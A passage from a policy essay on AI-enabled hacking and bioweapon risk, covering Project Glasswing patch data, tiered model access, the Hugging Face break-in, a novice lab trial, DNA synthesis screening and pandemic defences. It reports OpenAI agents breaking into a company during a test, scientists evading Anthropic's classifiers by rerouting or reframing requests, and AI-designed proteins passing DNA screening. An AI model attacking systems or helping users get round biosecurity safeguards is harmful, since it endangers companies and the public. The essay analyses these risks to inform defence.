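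Wider access might not have helped much at first, however. By May, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. More people searching the same open-source programs would have added to the backlog. Saxe's complaint is more persuasive for organisations that could find and fix flaws in their own systems without waiting for an outside maintainer.

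Delay probably hurts defenders less in biology. Stockpiling masks, tracking dangerous materials and screening DNA orders do not require access to the most capable model, though vaccine research may benefit from it. Several of these defences would also take longer to put in place than today's lag lasts. Waiting a year or two to publish a model that gives novices real help with a pathogen could therefore protect many people, provided governments used the time to build those defences.

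## Securing computer systems

Software developers have already had one adaptation buffer. It ran from April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, to August, when an open-weight model matched its skill at building exploits. The repairs defenders have made since April are the best evidence so far on whether world-level defences can keep up with AI.

### From finding a flaw to installing a patch

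A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. After someone finds a flaw, a specialist triages it by reproducing it to confirm that it is real and judging how serious it is. If the program belongs to somebody else, the finder reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers. They write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else and release it. Every user then has to install the new version.

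A delay at any step leaves the flaw open, but a delay in installing the patch is especially dangerous because attackers can work from it once it is published, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. A hospital that installs a patch a month late may be in more danger during that month than before anyone found the flaw.

Attackers seem to have the easier job, since they need one flaw while defenders have to fix them all. Suppose a program has N flaws, its developers fix a share d of them, and an attacker has a chance a of finding each one that is left. His chance of finding at least one is

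P = 1 − (1 − a)^(N(1 − d))

An attacker with a 5% chance of finding each of 100 flaws is almost certain to succeed if the developers fix none of them. His chance is still 92% if they fix 50, but falls to 40% if they fix 90 and to 5% if they fix all but one. The first 50 fixes therefore reduce his chance of success much less than the last ten.

The formula assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, but defenders can often do better than it predicts. They can search their own code before releasing it, and they know how they designed it, whereas an attacker may see only the finished product. If both sides use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a developer who searches first may leave an attacker little to find. Well-built programs also have several layers of protection. An attacker may need a flaw in each layer, and the developer can stop the attack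 by fixing any one of those flaws.

### Earlier bug-finding tools

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the software industry has been through a similar change. They point to fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which make it fail, and to symbolic execution, which works out what input would lead a program into a given state. For years these tools have searched for flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them for free.

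Yet tools for finding software flaws came to be used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that defenders paid for much of the tools' development and could use them more effectively because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Companies also began to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and browsers and operating systems improved, without anyone having to restrict computers or the internet.

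Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, caused billions of dollars in damage. They think government action might have reduced the harm.

The precedent is encouraging, but a fuzzer gives an attacker much less than Mythos Preview does. A fuzzer usually reports that a program crashed, and an expert still has to work out why and whether an attack is possible. Mythos Preview can find a flaw and build the attack. It also finds flaws that the older tools missed. Anthropic reports that the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

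The maintainers have patched both flaws. But the flaws' age means that many like them can build up beyond the reach of existing tools, then become visible all at once to whoever has the next tool. Giving everyone free access worked tolerably well for fuzzers, but who gets a new tool first matters more when it is a big advance on the last one.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

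In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including many software suppliers and providers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai had a model that was comparable at building exploits in less than three months.

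The partners found flaws much faster than before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's search of open-source code added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were serious.

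Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that these figures come from only 33 organisations and that developers had released over 9,300 patches. That is about 7% of the flaws found. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* notes that fewer than half of the partners in the survey disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the true share is probably higher.

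The figures on repairs vary enormously with who is responsible for the code.

| Code | Period | Flaws found | Repairs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | One version | 271 | 271 |
| Companies' own code, scanned with Claude Security | Three weeks | Not stated | Over 2,100 |
| Survey of 33 organisations, plus Anthropic's own search | April to October | Over 134,000 | Over 9,300 |
| Open-source projects in Anthropic's public ledger | To 2 November | 37,966, most not yet made public | 217 |

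Anthropic sells companies a tool called Claude Security for checking their own code. Its users patched far more flaws in three weeks than open-source maintainers are known to have patched in seven months, even though the tool then ran on Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is because companies can fix their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal process of private disclosure.

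### Outside checks on the open-source figures

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has followed the open-source work since April. According to his latest count, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total between 8 September and 2 November but recorded only 15 more fixes. Garrity calls the record "a staggering failure".

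Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings makes the programme look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. Only 7,349 of the findings had become public, and about 3% of those were marked as fixed. Anthropic also updates the ledger in infrequent batches and misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce. Garrity found 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws that he could credit to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Even if all 442 have been patched, the backlog is still very large.

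In its May update, Anthropic said the bottleneck was people's capacity to check flaws, report them and write patches. People have to check Mythos Preview's findings because some are false and others are less serious than the model rates them. By the time of the update, reviewers had examined 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but agreed that only 1,094 were serious. If maintainers had trusted the ratings, more than a third of the repairs they treated as urgent could have waited or been skipped.

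In October, Anthropic introduced an opt-in scanner for open-source projects, which leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The first results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were poor. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl may not be typical, but a maintainer who has to read four reports to find one minor flaw has less time to write patches.

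According to Garrity's figures, the ledger listed two findings as duplicates in September and over 1,650 by November. He had predicted this in his September update, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, because the longer a flaw goes unrepaired, the more likely someone else is to find it. Here the other finders were apparently helping to fix the flaws, but an attacker with a similar model could find the same ones before they are repaired, even if Anthropic doesn't disclose them.

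Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos, the restricted model, is better at finding flaws than other models. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. If Schneier is right, restricting Mythos gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic claimed. Either way, there are too few people to check and repair the flaws that models find.

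### Who gets the tools

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction when Anthropic announced it, accepting the case for giving the industry time to prepare. But an arrangement that begins with the largest companies can leave smaller ones uninformed. In May, lawmakers and others objected to limits on what partners could tell outsiders about the flaws they had found. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then changed its terms so that partners could share important findings more widely.

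Since August, companies can also have Mythos 5 scan their code without using the model directly. They receive only the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This gives them much of the benefit and makes it harder to use the model for other purposes. At the same time, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source maintainers, including for writing patches and automating repairs, as announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

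In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its other programme for security workers and created three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and checking whether a flaw is real. Regional hospitals, town utilities and individual open-source maintainers can apply. Red Team Access lets organisations use the model for authorised practice attacks. Specialized Access is for those authorised to test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

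Todd reports a test that compared the access levels using simulated multi-stage attacks. The ordinary public model refused at the first request every time. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none and completed 34, the same success rate as the model with no safeguards. A company can evidently adjust what different customers get, but a criminal who passed as a legitimate testing company would get nearly everything, so the company has to catch him by checking applicants and monitoring them afterwards.

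OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to customers even though the model's hacking ability had jumped about as much as Mythos Preview's. It also has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber for security workers who need to do more than its general models allow. The main difference from Glasswing in spring 2026 was who could use the underlying model. OpenAI's customers could start checking their own systems at once, but its safeguards had to hold against many more possible attackers.

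### Organisations that install patches late

These programmes still leave hospitals to install patches on their own computers. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England, although Microsoft had released a patch almost two months earlier for the flaw the worm exploited. Most of the infected computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, but the hospitals had not installed the patch.

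Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are badly defended now. They give no figures for how late such organisations install patches, but the causes of delay are familiar. A hospital may have to test an update against medical equipment and wait until it can safely restart the machines. A school may have nobody responsible for checking for updates.

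AI is adding to the work of patching. After Glasswing began, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its own releases to keep growing for some time. Customers' work doesn't grow in proportion, because suppliers often put many patches into one update, but more frequent updates do mean more testing and interruptions. An organisation that couldn't keep up before will fall further behind, while attackers have more published fixes to study.

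A town's water utility can apply for Defense Access, but a better model does little for it without someone who knows what to ask and can act on the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund both AI-assisted practice attacks on schools, hospitals and utilities and rewards for people who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration has instead proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps such organisations defend themselves.

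Some protections don't depend on installing each patch in time. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, logins that need more than a password, and detailed records that help staff detect an intruder. The Stimson Center suggests watching for unusual behaviour on a network, which can reveal an attack that uses a flaw nobody knew about. The second employee's approval in the hospital payroll can similarly stop a fraud even after an attacker has got into someone's email. These measures also take staff time, but a hospital can introduce most of them once, rather than repeating the work with every patch.

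### Attacks since April

Attackers have so far used few of the flaws that AI has found. Todd cites VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026, in which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws that Garrity credits to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a website publishing platform, and the other was in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a small file-sharing program.

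These figures are weak evidence of how often criminals use AI. They cover flaws that became public, often after a developer had repaired them, and they don't record what tools an attacker used. Neither count would include an unknown flaw that a gang found with GLM-5.3 and kept secret. If the gang used AI to attack an old flaw that a person had found, the attack would not count as exploitation of an AI-found flaw. Such attacks may be the greater danger to a school, because attackers don't need a new flaw if the school hasn't fixed the old ones.

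The figures weaken the prediction that AI's discovery of many flaws would quickly lead to many attacks on them. A security executive whom Todd quotes explains that attackers choose flaws they can reach and profit from, which rules out most flaws. But GLM-5.3's weights had been public for less than three months when Garrity made his latest count, and criminals may need longer to make a new tool part of their operations.

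The best-documented AI attack of the period happened in July, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that went wrong. The incident shows that AI agents can attack a real company with little human help, but not how many criminals are able or willing to use them that way.

### Hugging Face's defence with an open-weight model

Hugging Face detected the break-in partly by using AI to sort through its security records for warning signs. To work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, its staff first turned to leading closed models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they contained real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

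The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify which passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from distractions. This took hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials and the attack data from leaving the company.

Critics of safeguards quickly cited the case. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face was more cautious and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it.

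The case is good evidence that open weights can help defenders in an emergency. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models, but it was more useful than a stronger model that refused to do the work. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) points out that an American company under attack from an American model used a Chinese one to defend itself. A ban on Chinese models in American companies, which officials considered soon afterwards, would have taken that option away.

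Gated access could also have solved much of the problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. Defense Access now covers investigating break-ins, but Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days, which is too slow for a company that applies during an attack. Members also have to let Anthropic keep their data to watch for misuse, though Anthropic plans an option without this requirement. A company that doesn't want to send stolen credentials to anyone still has good reason to keep its own model.

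Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to do this, since its business is hosting open models and it already had the staff and computers to run a large one. A small hospital has neither, so it would probably need an outside security company to run the model for it.

### Well-funded and neglected systems

For well-funded software, the evidence since April favours defenders, provided they get the best models first. In October, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research model had built working attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that nobody outside the company has repeated the tests. Anthropic says it told the developers about the flaws and that fixes were available before it published the results. The work on Chrome alone led to 62 entries in the public catalogue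 of flaws, all rated serious.

The main attack on Chrome had to combine four flaws, so an attacker would have had to find all four before Google fixed any of them. But Google had been using Mythos Preview since April, and a newer model still found dozens of serious flaws. Mythos Preview had evidently missed some, and developers will probably have to repeat the search with each better model. If criminals ever get such a model first, they could have the advantage, at least until developers catch up.

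The balance is worse for open-source software that relies on volunteers. They can search their code with the same models, and some have the help of large companies, but they can't check and repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. More money would help because it could pay people to do that work.

Neglected systems may become less safe even as the software they use improves. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use to secure their connections, that would have let an attacker convincingly imitate a bank's website. The maintainers patched it, but a device is protected only once its manufacturer has put the patch into an update and somebody has installed it. Some manufacturers stop issuing updates while their devices are still in use. Owners then have to replace the devices or isolate them from the internet, and many schools and small hospitals can't easily afford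 either.

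## Securing the steps to a biological attack

Starting an epidemic takes physical work, whereas someone who finds a flaw in a hospital's software can attack it within minutes from another continent. The attacker needs to know which agent to use and how to make it, obtain the materials, have enough laboratory skill, and find a way to release the agent. The number of deaths then depends on how well doctors and officials respond. A chatbot helps most directly with knowledge, so people who doubt that anyone can restrict models for long focus on securing the other steps. Failure is also worse here than in computing, because an epidemic can't be reversed the way a company can restore its files from a backup.

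An attacker has to get through every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. Suppose that knowledge, materials, skill and release each stop half of the people who reach that step. Then 1 in 16 succeeds. If AI removed the knowledge barrier completely, 1 in 8 would succeed. If suppliers then turned away nine in ten of those seeking materials instead of half, the share would fall to 1 in 40, lower than before AI. The real numbers are unknown, and the steps are not independent, since a person who is good at one is often good at the next. But a strong barrier at one step can still make up for a weak one at another.

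### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps a beginner is a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

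A random half of the participants could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

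So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they chose afterwards, which suggests that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either hindering people somewhat or more than doubling their chance of success.

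The participants' experience helps explain the weak result. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. When participants tried to assemble DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents, and beginners could not tell that they were wrong. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

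Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate because the models date from mid-2025, novices will probably get better at using AI, and developers may connect it to equipment that does some of the manual work. But other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker, who has to acquire the materials, set up a laboratory and link all the steps together himself.

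By October 2026, nobody had published a similar trial with that year's models. The closest thing to an update is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which says the company's tests clearly showed that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. Anthropic can no longer say this of its newest models, and has put stronger safeguards on them. The company is expressing uncertainty, based on tests of models rather than of people in laboratories, but this is still a good reason not to apply the trial's result to later models.

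### Misuse by trained scientists

The same report describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence. The users were working scientists rather than novices, and several worked in state-supported programmes. Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm, and all of the research could also have medical uses.

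In the first case, a platform sold dozens of life scientists access to Anthropic's models in countries where the company does not offer them. One user asked for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, and the company banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days and later routed sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

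Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards on the stronger models restricted him to two of Anthropic's weakest, which gave mostly clerical help. But in a third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The safeguards also did little to hinder the last two cases, on venoms and toxins. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably recognise a user's intentions in such technical work, and that the strongest biological abilities can safely be offered only to approved users.

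Model-level measures therefore slowed some of these scientists and diverted others to less careful developers. World-level controls on materials would probably have slowed them even less, because a state laboratory already has materials, equipment and trained staff. Such controls are much more promising against an individual or a small group. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that laboratory skill is still a serious obstacle for them. Filtering biology papers out of an open model's training data would also make knowledge harder for them to get.

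### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Many biologists now order the DNA they need instead of extracting it from a living organism. They send a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. This is convenient for honest researchers, but a stranger can also ask a company to make part of a pathogen. In 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

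Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes the two parts of screening in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This lets the supplier fill a vaccine laboratory's order and refuse one from an unknown buyer with no good explanation.

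Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack calls it an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from those that don't. That is why some suppliers have asked the government to regulate them.

The value of screening depends heavily on what happens after a supplier refuses an order. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that each of those has a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 28% chance of getting the DNA. If he can try again elsewhere, five attempts give him an 81% chance. But if the police stop him after the first refusal, his chance stays at 28%. His chances are much better if he knows which suppliers don't screen.

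Sentinel Bio, a funder that also helped pay for the novice trial, has similar targets. By 2030, it wants over 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants the public rules to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers are lax, and DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

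### Dangerous proteins redesigned by AI

A database of known threats works poorly if AI can change a dangerous protein's sequence while keeping its function. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this on a computer in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source AI to design over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and gave the sequences to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*.

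Thousands of variants got through the screening. The researchers and the screening companies then developed and deployed a fix, after which, according to GlobalSpec, the systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. An attacker whose design slipped past the screening would face the same uncertainty and would still need the laboratory skill to find out whether it worked.

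The episode resembles the discovery and repair of a software flaw, except that the fix was easier to distribute. A few companies supply screening software to much of the industry, so they could fix it centrally, whereas every hospital has to install its own patches. The next generation of design tools may produce variants that look even less like the originals, so the screening systems will need continued testing and further repairs.

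### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and run mock attacks on the screening systems. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding.

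The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded bodies make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. The protection may extend further, because a supplier that serves both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone. But NTI points out that nothing requires this and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, so an attacker would look for such a supplier.

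Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes a report in the journal Science in which several biologists welcome the policy but see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fears that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them recognises it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules leave out machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering DNA made from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money for all its new duties.

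The policy has also been slow to arrive. It replaces the framework that President Biden ordered in 2023, and it came 15 months after President Trump's deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027, four years after Biden's order. A later president can revise it. Only a law could bind future administrations and cover private buyers, and Congress has two bills before it. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would make the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers.

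Support for such a law is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. AI companies have an interest in this, since screening puts the burden on DNA suppliers rather than on them, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

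The European Union has no such law yet. The European Commission included screening in the biotechnology act it proposed in December 2025, as ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, notes. In June 2026 the proposal still awaited formal scrutiny by the European Parliament and member states. The United Kingdom published non-binding guidance in October 2024, which *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* summarises. The guidance asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity, update that information every 18 months, and demand proof that a customer may legally obtain sequences from regulated organisms.

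Screening rules elsewhere are more mixed. An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it, and some have no screening rules at all. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers and proposes adding screening to the agenda of the American-Chinese AI talks. It argues that neither government would have to give up anything important. Screening is a better prospect for agreement than most controls on AI because neither side gains from letting strangers buy pathogens, and each can test the other's suppliers by sending them trial orders.

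### Noticing an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past all these barriers, the outcome depends on how soon anyone notices. Infected people shed a pathogen's genetic material into the sewers. Most wastewater monitoring tests for particular known viruses. A newer method, metagenomic sequencing, reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect pathogens nobody was looking for.

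Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If the number of infected people doubles every T days, a system that notices an outbreak at n₁ cases instead of n₂ gains

T × log₂(n₂/n₁)

days. With a doubling time of three days, noticing at 100 cases instead of 10,000 gives about 20 days' more warning. The gain is larger for a disease that spreads slowly and causes no symptoms for weeks, since doctors would take a long time to notice it without help.

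Sequencing all the genetic material in sewage is expensive because a new virus makes up a tiny share of it. Someone also has to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence comes from a threat or from one of the many harmless microbes that scientists have not catalogued. A warning is useful only if people act on it. Most American states did not tell people to stay at home until late March 2020, more than two months after the Covid-19 genome became public.

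### Masks and cleaner air

Respirators and clean air protect people against any airborne agent, even one that nobody has identified. A properly fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of test particles, whether they are dust or carry flu or a new virus. Industrial workers also use rubber half-masks with replaceable filters, which last for years and so suit a stockpile better than disposable masks.

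Evidence that masks protect whole populations is weaker than the laboratory evidence on filters. In a trial with over 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, researchers promoted cloth and surgical masks in some villages but not others. Mask-wearing rose from about 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic Covid cases fell by about 9%. The effect was modest, but most people in the villages still wore no mask, and surgical masks fit much less tightly than respirators. The trial is better evidence of how hard it is to get people to wear masks than of how well a good respirator would protect nurses or power-station staff during a deadly epidemic.

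Buildings can protect people who do nothing at all. A standard formula, the Wells–Riley equation, gives a person's chance of infection in a shared room as

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

where I is the number of infectious people in the room, q is the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p is how much air a person breathes per hour, t is the time spent in the room and Q is the flow of clean air. If a pupil has a 30% chance of catching a disease during a school day, five times as much clean air cuts that to about 7%. The clean air can come from outside, from a filter or from ultraviolet lamps that disable microbes as the air passes them.

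In the most convincing experiment, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward in a Lima hospital to guinea pigs on the roof. Of the animals breathing untreated air, 35% became infected, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the upper part of the ward. Results in people have been less impressive. A trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes found no significant fall in respiratory infections on its main measure. One likely reason is that residents also met in rooms without lamps, so treating only a few rooms may achieve much less than the formula predicts.

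Measures that are each too weak to stop an epidemic can stop it together. If each infected person would infect three others, masks that halved transmission would reduce that number to 1.5, and the epidemic would keep growing. If cleaner air then prevented 40% of the remaining infections, the number would fall to 0.9 (3 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the epidemic would shrink. This assumes that the two effects are independent and apply everywhere, including at home, where people rarely wear masks.

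| Measure | Must defenders know the agent? | Rough cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable half-masks | No | $20–40 each | On sale now |
| Portable air filters | No | A few hundred dollars a room | On sale now |
| Ultraviolet lamps | No | Often more than filters | On sale, but few buildings have them |
| Metagenomic sequencing of sewage | No | High for each sample | Early networks |
| New vaccine | Yes | Over $10 billion for Operation Warp Speed | Most of a year at best |

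### Amodei's objection

Amodei suspects that biology favours attackers because a defence may take years to develop and distribute, while an attack takes far less time. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid companies to develop and manufacture Covid vaccines unusually quickly. The programme began in May 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. Even with this success, about 300,000 Americans had died of the disease by then, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

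AI may not shorten vaccine development much. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. Nearly all the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing, which a better model can't simply skip. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new virus, partly by preparing for each family of viruses beforehand. Even if it succeeds, infections that double every three days would have doubled 33 times by then, enough to spread from a single case to everyone on Earth. In reality an epidemic slows as people change their behaviour or become immune, but a vaccine alone would still arrive too late.

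The objection is strong against defences that can start only after an attack, but much weaker against those that governments can put in place beforehand. A DNA supplier can refuse an order before any pathogen exists. A nurse with a reusable mask in her locker is protected on the first day, and good classroom filters protect pupils before anyone knows there is an epidemic. In the model of the exposed period, these measures can begin years before the capability appears. The masks and filters would also reduce ordinary flu, Covid and tuberculosis, so they would be useful even if nobody ever attacks.

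This reply also has limits. Clean air does nothing against a virus that mosquitoes carry, such as the one in the first of Anthropic's cases. Masks and filters can't protect people indefinitely, so people would still need a vaccine or treatment, though these barriers would give them time to develop one. The most serious limit is that few buildings have the equipment and few workers have the masks, although most of these products already exist. Amodei's asymmetry therefore describes the present fairly well, and this will change only if somebody pays for the equipment and masks.

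### What governments have paid for

Governments have tended to spend heavily during an emergency and cut back afterwards. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. By January 2022 it held more than 700 million, and the government gave 400 million of them to the public. American schools received about $190 billion in Covid relief through three laws passed in 2020 and 2021. They could spend some of it on ventilation, but the money was temporary and filters need replacing.

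Vaccine development has lost support in the United States. In August 2025 the health department ended 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest kind to redesign. The administration's budget proposal that year would have cut the national wastewater programme from about $125 million to $25 million. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. Screening costs taxpayers the least of these defences because suppliers pay for most of it. Yet under the new American policy, even NIST's part in screening is "subject to the availability of funding".

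## Choosing between restriction and defence

Officials who spend a year negotiating an agreement on open-weight models can't spend that year getting masks into hospitals, and NIST can't use money spent on chip inspectors to test DNA suppliers. Many people on each side want both restriction and defence, but they disagree about which should get most of the effort. The answer depends partly on how each kind of measure fails.

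### One chokepoint or many defences

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put most of their effort into resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation "relies on a single chokepoint", while resilience spreads defences across society.

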